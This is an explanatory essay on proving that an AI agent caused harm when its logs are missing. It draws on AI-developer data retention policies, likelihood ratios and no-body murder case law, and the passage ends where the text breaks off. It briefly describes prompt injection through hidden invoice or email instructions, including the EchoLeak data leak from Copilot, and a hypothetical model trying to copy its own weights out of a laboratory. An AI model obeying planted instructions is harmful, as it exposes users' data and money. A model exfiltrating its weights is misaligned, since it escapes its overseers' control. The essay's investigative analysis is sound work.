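# Proving that an AI system caused harm when its weights, logs or transcripts are missing

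## What must be proved, and which records can be missing

Investigators trying to establish whether an AI system caused harm first look for its artifacts, the records that would directly show what it did. These include the system's weights, which are the learned numbers needed to run the same model again, its activity log, which stores inputs, outputs, reasoning text and tool calls, and the transcripts of its conversations. Some of these are often missing because a company deleted them or refuses to hand them over, or because nobody kept them. A court, regulator or insurer must then decide from circumstantial evidence, meaning facts from which it infers the disputed one. Criminal courts have done this for centuries in murder cases without a body. Their experience applies only partly to AI, because people can copy software and run it again, and a legislature can order companies to keep it.

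A hypothetical firm pays its suppliers through an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself with tools such as a browser or a banking interface. One day, $400,000 moves from the firm's account to one that belongs to none of its suppliers. The firm blames the agent. The operator, a software company that runs the agent on a model it rents from a large AI developer, says the log of the agent's session no longer exists.

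### Harm, cause and responsibility

The dispute mixes three questions: whether a harm occurred, whether the AI system caused it, and who answers for it.

The bank statement shows the harm. Whether the loss also counts as an AI incident depends on its cause. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) gives the definition used by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to harm. The harm may be injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The lost $400,000 is harm to property, so the loss is an AI incident if an AI system directly or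 indirectly led to it.

That condition is hard to prove because the payment could have gone wrong in several ways. An employee may have typed the wrong account number, or a thief may have used the agent's login. The agent may have misread an invoice or followed instructions that a fraudster hid in one, which security researchers call prompt injection. Even a complete answer about cause would leave the third question open. If the log turned up and showed the agent copying a wrong digit, the firm and the operator could still dispute whether the operator had promised a human check on large payments.

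Criminal courts divide a case along similar lines. In an opinion on NMOneSource, the state's legal database, a New Mexico appeals court wrote that a prosecutor must generally prove that loss or harm occurred, that someone's criminal conduct caused it, and that the defendant was that person. The *corpus delicti*, Latin for "body of the crime", covers the harm and its criminal cause. In California, it doesn't include the culprit's identity, as Blease (2008) explained in *People v. Miranda*. The term comes up mostly when a defendant has confessed, because many American courts want independent evidence of the crime before convicting on a confession.

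Corpus delicti only partly fits AI, because an AI system can cause harm without a crime. If a fraudster planted instructions in the invoice, the payments case has a corpus delicti even if nobody ever identifies the fraudster. If the agent misread a digit, the AI system still caused the loss, but there was no crime and so no corpus delicti.

In the payments case, everyone agrees that something happened, and only the cause is unknown. Most lawsuits are like this because a plaintiff needs a loss to sue over. The situation is different when a former employee of an AI laboratory alleges that a model tried to copy its own weights to an outside server during an internal test, and the laboratory denies it. No outsider lost anything, and there is no bank statement to start from. Under the OECD's definitions, the event, if real, might be only an "AI hazard", something that could plausibly have led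 to an incident. This case is closer to a murder case without a body, because it is unclear whether the event happened at all.

### The records an investigator wants

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists useful records, using accident investigation in fields such as aviation as a model. It sorts the causes of an incident into three groups. System factors come from how people built the agent: its training, standing instructions and scaffolding (the code that passes text between the model, the user and the tools). Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information the agent encountered. Cognitive errors are failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly. The paper uses this term for visible behaviour, without implying a human-like mind. It then matches each record to the causes that record can reveal. The table below follows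 the paper's list, with the payments case added.

| Record | What it shows | Use in the payments case |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The standing instructions for every session | Whether the agent had orders to confirm new accounts with a person |
| User prompts | What people asked for | Whether an employee supplied the wrong number |
| External information | The emails, files and web pages the agent read | Whether an invoice carried hidden instructions |
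| Scaffolding logs | What the surrounding code passed on, filtered or missed | Whether software garbled the number after the model wrote it |
| Reasoning traces | The steps the model wrote out before acting | Whether the text mentions that the account was new |
| Responses and actions | What the system produced and did | Whether the agent ordered the transfer at all |
| Log metadata | Times, sessions and model identifiers | Whether a session matches the bank's time stamp |
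| Documentation and change logs | How the developer built and altered the system | Whether an update came just before the error |
| Settings and access to the model | The conditions for running it again | Whether the same invoice leads to the same transfer |
| Tool records | What each tool allowed, returned or got wrong | Whether the supplier database held a false number |

The row on responses and actions matters most for proving whether the AI system caused the loss. The other rows mainly help explain why it happened. This difference matters when a log is missing, because the bank that received the order may have a good substitute for the record of the action but will have nothing on the agent's reasoning.

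Even in a full log, a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its answer, as Ezell and colleagues point out. A browser agent's log may also fail to show what the user or agent agreed to in an earlier session.

One real example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Researchers reported the flaw, and Microsoft fixed it. Public notices describe what happened but leave two possible explanations. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or it may have identified them and complied anyway. Investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the reasoning traces to determine which explanation is correct. They would also need the change logs to judge the repair.

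### Destroyed, withheld, expired or never made

The answer that the log "no longer exists" is vague. The operator may have destroyed the log after hearing about the payment, or deleted it under a routine schedule adopted long before. It may still have the log and be withholding it, in which case the answer is false. It is also possible that nobody made a log, although "no longer exists" implies that someone did.

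Companies can have legitimate reasons to withhold logs, which hold personal data and business secrets. Ezell and colleagues note that uncertainty about liability also discourages companies from documenting incidents at all. With AI agents, the records were often never made. AI Investigations, a practitioner's website, reports that no standard exists for preserving the state of an agent's session, the text in the model's context when it failed, or the tool calls the agent carried out.

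Expiry is the easiest of the four to check, because the main developers publish how long they keep records. The most common limit is 30 days. OpenAI's API lets other companies' software call its models. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days, and these may include prompts and responses. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* sets the same limit for API inputs and outputs. The compliance logs that OpenAI provides to enterprise customers also last 30 days, and customers who want them for longer have to keep downloading them.

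Google's retention periods vary by product. It keeps Gemini API prompts, context and outputs for 55 days to detect abuse, according to its *Abuse monitoring*. Developers have separate logs, which are also kept for a maximum of 55 days by default, according to Google's *Data logging and sharing*. A project owner can shorten this to as little as seven days or turn logging off. For most of its own models on its cloud platform, Google logs prompts only after automated classifiers flag suspicious activity. It keeps those prompts for up to 90 days, and customers with a master agreement are exempt by default. For certain models from other developers, including Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra, it logs every prompt and response and keeps them for up to 30 days.

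Some records last much longer. If Anthropic's classifiers flag a conversation for breaching its usage policy, the company may keep the conversation for two years and the classifiers' scores for seven. Under Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company may keep consumers' chats in de-identified form for up to five years if they let it train on them. OpenAI's interface for agents stores each application's working data until someone deletes it. If the payments agent ran on that interface, expiry would be a poor explanation for the loss of that data.

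OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises approved API customers that, under zero-retention contracts, the company keeps no prompts or responses after processing a request. Last summer, Anthropic required business customers to accept 30 days' retention when using its strongest models. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reason, that some attacks "span multiple requests" and so can't be detected by checking any single one. Enterprises objected, and Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026) reported in September that the company was backing away from the requirement.

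Anthropic's current rule is a compromise. Under its *Covered Models*, the default minimum retention period for the Claude Fable and Mythos models is still 30 days, but eligible customers may, for a limited time, use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications. Anthropic is also introducing a system that lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. OpenAI has a similar arrangement, in which automated checks run on content the customer stores and OpenAI staff see only the category and severity of an alert. Google's cloud customers must take specific steps to reach zero retention, according to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*.

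All these contracts govern the developer's copy. The operator may have kept its own, so a transcript may exist even if the developer truthfully reports having none. If the firm notices the payment only when it closes its books 45 days later, a log kept for 30 days will already be gone, while one kept for 55 days will be available for ten more. OpenAI and Anthropic both make exceptions where the law requires longer retention. Ezell and colleagues propose that companies voluntarily keep logs longer for riskier uses, such as an agent with access to a user's accounts for making purchases.

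### How sure a decision-maker must be

A standard of proof is how confident a decision-maker must be to find a claim proved. In most civil cases the claim must be more likely true than not. In a criminal case the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. American law also has an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing evidence", for some civil matters. The firm could therefore recover its money from the operator on evidence too weak to convict someone of fraud.

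Some steps in a case can require less proof. When a California prosecutor relies on a confession, the other evidence need only support a "reasonable inference" that someone's criminal conduct caused the harm, according to the commentary in Justia's *CALCRIM No. 359. Corpus Delicti*, a model jury instruction. The prosecutor must still prove the whole case beyond reasonable doubt.

The public databases of AI incidents are designed to require less proof than any court does at trial. According to Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, that nonprofit archive records "publicly documented allegations" and does not rule on them. Editors need only one adequate source. They ask whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the AI system, and they write "allegedly" or "reportedly" where the facts are in dispute. They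 normally leave out failures that occur only in testing, so the laboratory allegation would probably not be included.

The OECD's AI incident monitor relies only on news articles. According to the *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models sort news events into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. If articles about the same event get different labels, the event gets the most common one. The OECD does not verify the underlying reports.

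The AI Incident Database relies on the press, and Hoffmann (2025) warns in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* that it over-represents events that attract attention. Hoffmann adds that outsiders generally cannot tell which model was inside a harmful system. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also found that voluntary databases often lack the information people need to learn from an incident. According to Ezell and colleagues, the databases hold no activity logs, system details or tool records. If a newspaper reported the firm's complaint about its $400,000, the payments case could appear in both collections within days, but the entries would add nothing to what is known about who or what sent the money.

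A likelihood ratio measures how far a piece of evidence should move an opinion. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying it by the odds one gave the claim beforehand gives the odds afterwards:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the firm's auditors start with odds of 1 to 2, a probability of one third, that the agent, not a person, sent the payment. They then learn that the order reached the bank at 3:12 a.m. through the agent's login. They judge the chance of this at 90% if the agent sent the payment and 15% if a person did, since few employees work at that hour and a thief would have needed the login. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.15 = 6, so the posterior odds are ½ × 6 = 3, or 3 to 1, which is a probability of 75%.

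That is enough for "more likely than not" but well short of what a criminal conviction requires. Courts generally decline to quantify reasonable doubt, but with 95% (odds of 19 to 1) as a rough stand-in, the auditors would have needed a ratio of 38. They could reach it with more evidence, as long as they do not count the same fact twice. For example, an operator's invoice that shows activity at 3:12 a.m. adds little to the bank's time stamp.

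The starting odds matter just as much. Someone who started at 1 to 100 would finish at 6 to 100 after seeing the same evidence, and would still be confident that a person sent the money. Disputes like the laboratory one often depend on the starting odds, because people disagree about how plausible the alleged event was before any evidence came in.

The same calculation applies to the missing log. If a 30-day deletion schedule would have erased it no matter who sent the payment, its absence is equally probable either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds do not change.

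## Court cases that proved a death without a body

If the absence of a log proves nothing, the case has to rest on other evidence, and courts trying murders learned early that this can lead to serious mistakes. On 16 August 1660 William Harrison, a steward of about seventy, walked two miles from Campden in Gloucestershire to collect rents and did not come home. His wife sent a servant, John Perry, to meet him, and Perry stayed out all night as well. The next morning the family learned that a woman had found Harrison's hat, comb and neckband on the highway. The hat and comb were cut, and the neckband was bloody. Crowds from the town searched for a body and found none.

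The main record of what followed is Overbury's *A True and Perfect Account of the Examination, Confession, Trial* (1676). In custody Perry blamed a tinker, then a gentleman's servant, and after about a week his own mother and brother. He said he had seen his brother strangle Harrison and that they had meant to throw the body into the sink by a mill. Searchers looked for it in the sink, the town's fish-pools and the ruins of a burnt house. In September a judge refused to try the three for murder because there was no body, but a different judge tried them the following spring. Perry now said he had been mad when he made the accusation, but the jury convicted all three and they were hanged. Harrison came home alive in 1662 and said that horsemen had carried him off to a ship and that he had been a slave in Turkey. Later writers have doubted much of that story.

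The jury in the case now called the Campden Wonder seemed to have several pieces of evidence: the damaged hat and bloody band, a knotted string that had dropped from the brother's pocket, and an eyewitness. Almost all of it depended on John Perry. He said he had cut the hat himself and left it on the road to suggest a robbery, and he identified the string as the murder weapon. The searches were the only real check on his account, and they found nothing.

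### Hale's advice

Matthew Hale, England's chief justice from 1671 to 1676, wrote that he would not find anyone guilty of an unlawful killing without proof that it had happened, "or at least the body found". *I Ain't Got No Body* (Greene, 2003) traces this advice to two executions. In the first, a girl disappeared, and witnesses had heard her beg her uncle not to kill her. When the court ordered him to produce her, he brought an impostor. The court discovered the deception, and he was executed for murder. The niece returned when she was old enough to claim her inheritance. In the second, a man who had helped with a kidnapping was executed for murder, and the victim later returned unharmed.

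Hale's statement allows a conviction without a body if something else proves the killing. Greene shows that courts often ignored this alternative and required a body, as New York's highest court did in 1858. Texas law required a body, or an identifiable part of one, until 1974. The objection to such a strict rule is that it rewards killers for hiding the body, which is easy to do at sea.

In an old English case, a jury convicted a sailor named Hindmarsh of killing his captain, although the body was missing. A witness had seen Hindmarsh throw the captain overboard, and there was blood on Hindmarsh's clothes. His lawyers argued that other ships had been near enough to rescue the captain. The court told the jury it could convict if it found that Hindmarsh had killed the captain before the body hit the water, since no ship could then have saved him.

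### Two disappearances in the 1950s

Hindmarsh's jury had an eyewitness, but the English courts had neither an eyewitness nor a confession in *R v Onufrejczyk* (1955). The California judge Shinn recounted that case at length in his opinion in *People v. Scott* (1959).

Onufrejczyk, a Polish farmer, owned a failing farm with a partner, Sykut. The two had quarrelled, and Sykut was to sell his share to Onufrejczyk for £700. If Onufrejczyk couldn't pay, the farm would go up for sale. He had no money. Sykut vanished on 14 December 1953. The police found specks of blood on the kitchen wall. Onufrejczyk accepted that the blood was Sykut's, but said his partner had cut his hand in the field and shaken it on coming indoors.

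He gave several accounts of where Sykut was. He falsely told a sheriff's officer that Sykut had gone to see a doctor. He wrote to people that Sykut had gone to Poland, but letters from Sykut's wife in Poland showed that he had never arrived. He told the police that three men had taken Sykut away at gunpoint in a large dark car on the evening of 18 December.

Meanwhile Onufrejczyk asked one acquaintance to help him forge agreements with Sykut's signature and another to impersonate Sykut at a solicitor's office. He also arranged to be sent registered letters that supposedly held large sums but contained blank paper. A blacksmith remembered Sykut collecting a horse on the 14th. Onufrejczyk tried to persuade him to say it was the 17th, which would have closed most of the gap between that visit and the supposed kidnapping.

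The appeal court upheld the conviction. It held that a jury may infer death from circumstantial evidence, provided the judge warns that the evidence "must lead to one conclusion only". The court treated the blood as a minor point. The case rested mostly on the failed explanations and on the defendant behaving as if his partner would never turn up to contradict him.

Evelyn Scott, a wealthy woman of 63, disappeared from her house in Los Angeles on 16 May 1955. Her husband, L. Ewing Scott, had no income and lived on hers. He said he had gone out to buy her tooth powder and returned to find her and her car gone. The prosecution had no body, no sign of violence and no confession. Evelyn was sociable, and much of the roughly 6,000-page trial transcript concerned her habits.

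Her friends testified that they had seen, telephoned or written to her for years and had heard nothing about her leaving. Her doctors said she was healthy in body and mind. She had $65,844 in Los Angeles bank accounts and $10,000 in each of ten banks elsewhere. The police found two pairs of her glasses and a denture with five teeth under leaves and ashes on the hillside next door. Her dentist had never seen her without the denture. Shinn reasoned that she would not have left without these things or thrown them away.

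Much of the remaining evidence concerned the husband's conduct. On the morning after she vanished, an unidentified caller cancelled her beauty shop appointment and all future ones. The husband cancelled the insurance on $6,500 of her jewellery, effective the same day. Two days later he forged her signature to get into her safe-deposit box. He also forged it on 23 travellers' cheques, gave her jewellery to a new girlfriend, and told another woman that he would wait seven years, until his wife could be declared legally dead. He variously told friends that she was ill, drunk or in a sanatorium. He fled to Canada as a court date on forgery and theft charges approached.

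The defence tried to show that Evelyn Scott might still be alive by calling witnesses who thought they had seen her, but the jury didn't believe them. A store manager recognised her from photographs. A railway clerk said he had sold her a ticket to New York that July, but the railway's records contradicted him.

Shinn required more than a strong suspicion of guilt. The proved facts and the reasonable inferences from them had to establish "the nonexistence of any reasonable hypothesis of innocence", and it was up to the jury to decide whether they did. His court asked only whether reasonable people could have reached the jury's conclusion, and it found no rational alternative in the record. After his release from prison in 1978, Scott confessed that he had killed his wife with a rubber mallet, according to A&E True Crime's *No Corpse?* (2020).

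### The inference in steps

The reasoning in these cases comes down to four steps:

1. The missing person had an established pattern of life, and it stopped.
2. Every channel that should show the person alive is silent.
3. The innocent explanations fail.
4. The accused acts as if the person will not return.

A recent appeal followed the same steps, with phone records instead of dinner invitations. In November 2025 the Michigan Court of Appeals upheld Brad Cournaya's conviction for the murder of Krista Lueth, a 34-year-old student who disappeared on 11 November 2008 (*People of the State of Michigan v Brad Cournaya*, 2025). She had never missed a session of her entomology class or her gardening course, and she had just taken home a half-finished insect collection to work on. Three days after she disappeared, a friend found her cat in the apartment without food or water, although several witnesses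 said she would never have left it to starve.

After that date she used no bank account or credit card, contacted no friend or relative, and never replaced her identity card. In 2021 a police analyst searched state and national databases and found no sign of her. This kind of inactivity is stronger evidence when it breaks a regular habit. Years without a transaction in a current account are strong evidence of death if the owner had used it every week, but would prove little if the owner had rarely used it.

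The Michigan court was less strict than Shinn on the third step. It accepted that there were other possible, if implausible, explanations for the disappearance, but said a prosecutor "need not negate every reasonable theory consistent with the defendant's innocence". The prosecutor only has to convince a reasonable jury beyond reasonable doubt, despite whatever evidence the defence offers, and Cournaya offered none. The practical difference between the two courts may be small, since a jury that still takes an innocent explanation seriously ought to have a reasonable doubt. But under the Michigan wording, the prosecutor does not have to disprove theories that nobody has put forward.

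Cournaya, a former boyfriend, called Lueth six times on the afternoon she vanished and never called her again. He changed his phone number two days later, threw a second phone in a dumpster and told the police he had not been in contact with her on the 11th. This conduct suggests that he knew she was dead, but someone can know about a death without having caused it. The court distinguished an earlier Michigan case, *Fisher*, on that ground.

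Other records placed Cournaya near Lueth's belongings. At 8:03 p.m. on the 11th, her phone received an unanswered call through a tower beside a stretch of highway. At 8:05, a sheriff's deputy stopped there to help the driver of a broken-down truck and wrote down the licence plate, which was Cournaya's, in his daily log. Detectives came across the log in 2009, searched the roadside and found Lueth's identity card, her debit card and her phone in pieces. By the time of the trial, the deputy remembered nothing about the stop. The phone record and the log were valuable largely because neither was made for a murder investigation.

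The fourth step is the weakest. Frightened people can act as if they are guilty when they are innocent, as Hale's uncle did when he brought a false niece to court. Greene criticises *People v. Bierenbaum* (2002), the New York decision that upheld a surgeon's conviction for his wife's murder, for treating motive, opportunity and guilty-looking behaviour as sufficient by themselves. He calls this the faulty arithmetic of "0 + 0 = 1". The slogan is too strong, because pieces of evidence that each prove little can prove more together. But he is right that a jury risks another mistake each time it infers one fact from another that it has also inferred. His objection has less force against *Scott*, where the husband cancelled the insurance from the next day, which a man expecting his wife home had no reason to do.

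### Why separate signs add up

New Zealand's courts had upheld a similar conviction in *The King v. Horry* (1952). The accused had told his wife's mother that a German submarine sank the ship carrying the couple to England. No such ship existed. As Shinn quotes it, the New Zealand court relied on "the concurrence of so many separate facts". The important word is "separate", and likelihood ratios show why. For two pieces of evidence, A and B:

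ratio for A and B together = ratio for A × ratio for B, once A is known

Suppose each of four signs is five times as probable if the missing person is dead as if she is alive, and that none of them makes another more likely in either case. Together they multiply the odds that she is dead by 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625, so starting odds of 1 to 50 would become 625 to 50, a probability of about 93%. Now suppose all four come from one witness, who would have reported all four whether he was truthful or lying. Once the first is known, the other three don't change the odds. The odds then reach only 5 to 50, a probability of about 9%, and the Perrys' jury was much closer to this position than it realised.

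If Evelyn Scott had decided to hide, she would have avoided all her friends, so after the first few report hearing nothing from her, each additional report adds almost no evidence that she died. The bank accounts and the denture add a good deal more, since she would still have needed money and her denture while in hiding.

### Conviction rates, and people who came back

The United States has had more than 500 known no-body murder trials since 1843, according to A&E True Crime, last updated in September 2025. About 86% of these trials end in conviction, compared with 70% for murder cases in general. Prosecutors know how hard no-body cases are and mostly bring them after long investigations that have produced strong evidence, so the higher rate doesn't show that a missing body helps the prosecution. If police suspected murder in 1,000 disappearances and prosecutors charged only the 50 strongest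 cases, 43 convictions would give a success rate of 86%, which would leave out the other 950 cases.

Tad DiBiase, a former federal prosecutor who tracks murder cases without a body, says the evidence in solid ones tends to be of three kinds. The first is forensic and technological evidence, including DNA, phone-tower records and camera footage. The second is what friends or relatives reveal about the killer, and the third is the defendant's confession to the police.

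A conviction rate also can't show how often juries were right, because a wrongful conviction counts as a success. The error usually comes to light only if the missing person is alive and somebody notices. That happened in the cases already described and in Vermont, where the Boorn brothers, convicted in 1819 after false confessions, were spared hanging when their supposed victim turned up. In 2003 an Australian court was trying Leonard Fraser for several murders when one of his alleged victims, Natasha Ryan, reappeared after more than four years. Arkansas hanged a man named Hudspeth in 1892 for killing George Watkins, and six months later Hudspeth's lawyer said he had found Watkins on a farm in Kansas, but DiBiase, who has studied the case, thinks it was a different man.

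A court can also correctly infer that someone died but be wrong about the cause. In Germany, four people confessed to killing Rudolf Rupp, a farmer who had vanished in 2001, and a court convicted them without a body. In 2009, his car was recovered from the Danube with his body inside. It had apparently ended up there after an accident, and a retrial overturned the convictions.

### The payments case

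In the payments case, the firm's own books show that the agent normally reads an invoice, looks up the supplier and sends the payment. That night, the activity departed from this pattern rather than stopping. The records to check are those that would show whether someone or something else was acting at the time. There are three main alternatives to the agent as the cause, and each should leave traces outside the missing log.

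| Explanation | Traces to expect | Who may hold them |
|---|---|---|
| An employee used the agent's credentials | A sign-in from a work or home computer, someone looking up the password, a personal link to the receiving account | The firm, its network provider, the bank |
| An outside attacker stole the login | An unfamiliar device or network address, earlier failed sign-ins, a phishing email, money moved on within hours | The bank, the email provider, the receiving bank |
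| An ordinary software fault outside the model | The same error in other payments, a recent update, an account number copied from the wrong record | The firm's accounts department, the operator, other customers |
| The agent sent it | A call to the model just before 3:12 a.m., a supplier lookup, an email or invoice with the same account number | The AI developer, the supplier database, the firm's inbox |

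These explanations overlap when an attacker hides instructions in an invoice and the agent carries them out. The attacker does not need the login, so investigators cannot rule out an attacker by ruling out a stolen password. Even if they find an attacker, the agent may still have taken the harmful action.

The auditors had reached odds of 3 to 1 that the agent, not a person, sent the payment. Suppose the bank's records now show that the order came from the operator's server. The auditors put the chance of this at 90% if the agent sent the payment and 10% if a person did, since a person would normally have used another machine. The record is therefore 9 times as likely if the agent sent the payment, which raises the odds to 27 to 1. That is a probability of about 96%, above the rough 95% threshold for proof beyond reasonable doubt.

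It is also misleading because the sum compares the agent only with a person. A fault in the payment software would have used the same server and login, so this evidence doesn't distinguish a fault from the agent. To exclude a fault, the auditors would have to look for the same error in other customers' payments, or for a bill showing that the model ran at 3:12. Even that bill would show only that the model was running, so the software could still have garbled a correct number afterwards.

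English judges faced a similar difficulty after Don Banfield vanished from his London home in 2001. A jury convicted his wife and daughter of murdering him. The defence accepted that one of the women had probably killed him, but an appeal court overturned both convictions because the prosecution had not proved that they acted together, and showing that one of two people is guilty is not enough to convict either. This uncertainty might matter less to a civil court in the payments case, if the operator supplied both the model and the software around it and would be liable for harm caused by either.

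The accused's later behaviour, such as fleeing to Canada or giving away the jewellery, has no good counterpart in a case about an AI agent. The operator's staff might switch off the agent's payment tool the next morning or quietly warn other customers, which would suggest they believed the agent was at fault. But they could be wrong, and a careful company might do the same before it knew what had happened. The law has separate rules for what to infer if the log was deleted.

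The steps can also work against an accusation. In the laboratory case, a former employee says that a model tried to copy its weights to an outside server. The weights are a very large file, so if copying had started, the network equipment should have recorded the traffic, and the outside server's owner should have a record of the connection. If both were keeping records that day and neither has any sign of a transfer, a large one probably didn't happen. But an attempt that failed at the first command could have left no trace in either set of records.

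## Why a confession needs independent proof that a crime happened

When an event leaves no trace, an admission may be the only evidence of it. Suppose an engineer at an AI laboratory admits to ordering a model to copy its weights to an outside server, but the network records show no transfer. A prosecutor charging the engineer with stealing trade secrets would have very little evidence besides the confession.

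Almost every American court refuses to convict a defendant solely on a confession made outside court. Courts that follow the traditional corpus delicti rule require other evidence that the crime happened, while courts that follow the newer trustworthiness standard require other evidence that the confession is reliable.

Many historians trace the older rule to the Campden Wonder, and American writers usually add the Boorn case. Russell Colvin disappeared from Manchester, Vermont, in 1812. Seven years later his brothers-in-law, Jesse and Stephen Boorn, came under suspicion. Jesse accused Stephen of killing Colvin, and Stephen eventually wrote a confession. A jury convicted both, and Stephen was waiting to be hanged when someone found Colvin in New Jersey. Taylor, a lawyer for the city of Phoenix, wrote in Arizona Attorney (2005) that Colvin had left because he was tired of his wife.

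### What the prosecutor must show first

As the Utah Supreme Court explains in *State v. Mauchley* (2003), the prosecutor first presents evidence from outside the confession of the corpus delicti, the fact that a crime happened. In a murder case, that means evidence of a death and of a criminal cause. The prosecutor can then use the confession to prove everything else, including the killer's identity and intentions.

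The rule aims only to prevent convictions for crimes that never happened, so the first stage does not require independent proof of who committed the crime. If it did, prosecutors would have to build almost the whole case before using the confession, and would gain little from it.

The independent evidence can be circumstantial, and most courts do not require much of it. In Colorado, while the rule lasted, "slight" evidence was enough if it could convince a jury that the crime had happened. Arizona requires enough evidence for a reasonable inference that somebody committed the crime. Utah was stricter and required clear and convincing evidence that a death was criminal. If the evidence is insufficient, a Michigan jury should never hear the confession, while a Minnesota jury may hear it but cannot convict on it.

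The prosecution failed to meet even this low requirement in *People v. McMahan* (1996), a Michigan Supreme Court case in which no body was found. On 13 August 1985 Carolyn Kenyon left her apartment with James McMahan, barefoot and without her purse or medication. She said she would be back by midnight, but nobody saw her again. Almost five years later, detectives were questioning McMahan about the murder of a ten-year-old girl when he confessed to killing Kenyon as well. He said he had stabbed her, buried her in his basement for a couple of days, moved the body and finally put it in a city dumpster.

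The police found a place in the basement where someone seemed to have dug and refilled a hole, but they could not tell when. A dog picked up human scents in the crawl space, but nobody could identify whose they were. More than 44 witnesses described the search for Kenyon. The court accepted that she was dead, since her disappearance had no other reasonable explanation. But it found no evidence of blood, a weapon, a motive or a history of violence. It upheld a lower court's decision to overturn the conviction because only the confession indicated that a crime had caused her death.

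The judges contrasted this with two earlier Michigan cases. In one, a witness had heard the defendant beating the victim shortly before she vanished. In the other, a husband who had often fought with his wife gave away her belongings after she disappeared. Such behaviour, which also helped to convict Onufrejczyk and Scott, can supply the missing evidence of a crime. The rule therefore, awkwardly, gives more protection to a killer who behaves normally afterwards than to one who panics.

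### When the confession itself is on trial

The federal courts changed their approach in *Opper v. United States* (1954). In January 1951, the Air Force rejected goggles that Opper, a Chicago subcontractor, had supplied for its survival kits. Hollifield, an Air Force employee, then argued for accepting them, and within two weeks the Air Force reversed its decision. Opper later told the FBI that he had given Hollifield $1,000 in cash on 14 April and another $200 soon afterwards, but said the money was a loan and denied any crime.

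The U.S. Supreme Court held that even a statement denying guilt needs independent support if it admits a fact the prosecution has to prove, because police can be overzealous, suspicion puts people under strain, and nobody has cross-examined a statement made outside court. The Court required only "substantial independent evidence" that the statement could be trusted, not independent proof of the whole crime. The government had a record of a call from Hollifield's home to Opper the day before the alleged payment, an airline ticket to Chicago in Hollifield's name for the day itself, and a $1,000 cheque that Opper cashed two days later.

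These records matched what Opper had said about the money, so the jury could believe him on that point even though the records did not show a bribe. The prosecution also had to prove that Hollifield had done something for Opper in return, which it did with separate evidence about the goggles. Under the trustworthiness standard, a supported confession can therefore prove part of a crime, but the prosecution must still prove every part beyond reasonable doubt.

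Thumma and Brodman (2024), in *On "Vague Latin Phrases" and Criminal Confessions*, point out that the Federal Rules of Evidence, in force since 1975, do not include the *Opper* requirement in the provision that normally admits a defendant's own confession. Federal courts still apply the requirement. Taylor counted at least 11 states that had moved to some version of the standard by 2005, though most states still used the older rule.

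Utah's court called the corpus delicti rule "anachronistic" and replaced it in the case of a man who had reported his own fraud. In 1995 Brent Mauchley claimed that he had fallen into an open manhole in Salt Lake City. The manhole was open, he went to an emergency room that evening, and the city's insurer paid him a settlement without ever doubting the fall. About six months later he went to a police station and said he had made the story up after seeing the hole. Filing a claim and receiving a settlement are not crimes, so the prosecution lacked the independent evidence of fraud that the rule required.

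The Colorado Supreme Court followed in *People v. LaRosa* (2013). Jason LaRosa had told his wife, his mother, his pastor, a police dispatcher and a police officer that he had sexually assaulted his two-year-old daughter at a recreation centre. There was no physical evidence or eyewitness, and the child remembered nothing. The centre's logs showed he had visited several times. LaRosa said at trial that he had confessed to things that never happened, and that he had been exhausted and had money and marriage problems, but the jury convicted him.

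The Colorado judges abandoned the old rule and instead listed three things that can support a confession: evidence that matches facts in the confession, evidence that both shows the crime happened and matches those facts, and the circumstances in which the person confessed. Any one can be enough.

Neither Utah nor Colorado could apply its new standard to the defendant whose case prompted it, because he was entitled to rely on the old law. Mauchley's conviction stayed overturned, and LaRosa was acquitted.

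### The states that kept the old rule

Michigan heard the same arguments in *McMahan* and kept the traditional rule. Minnesota also kept it, mainly because its legislature had written the rule into a statute in 1851. In the Minnesota Supreme Court case *State v. Holl* (2021), a man had confessed to several sexual assaults on his stepdaughter. She described a number of assaults in court, but not the one he said had happened while they were scouting for deer. The court threw out the conviction for that incident and held that each charged offence needs its own independent evidence, so proof that a defendant did similar things on other occasions is not enough. Minnesota also applies the rule to minor offences, and it once protected a man who had admitted to keeping ferrets without a permit.

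In *State v. Hill* (2025), the Minnesota Supreme Court held that the evidence independent of a confession must point to the offence as a whole but need not support each element separately. Hill had pushed a woman into a closet and choked her, then told the police that he had been thinking of raping her. A lower court overturned his conviction for attempted rape because nobody else had said anything about a sexual motive. The supreme court reinstated the finding that the independent evidence was sufficient.

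North Carolina accepts either kind of support. Smith's *State v. Messer, Uncorroborated Confessions & the Corpus Delicti Rule* describes a man who admitted shooting his victim in the head and taking $104 from his wallet. A revolver, the wound and the victim's blood on the man's jacket supported his account of the shooting, but only his confession showed that any money was missing. The appeal court still let the confession prove the robbery. In Minnesota, the prosecutor would have needed separate evidence of the robbery.

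### What each rule gets wrong

The older rule doesn't protect an innocent person who confesses to a real crime. A murder victim's body is independent evidence of a crime, so the rule is satisfied even if a false confession identifies the wrong killer. The Utah judges saw no good reason to protect people who confess to crimes that never happened but not people who falsely confess to real ones. They also noted that the Campden Wonder case might have passed the test, since the damaged hat suggested a crime.

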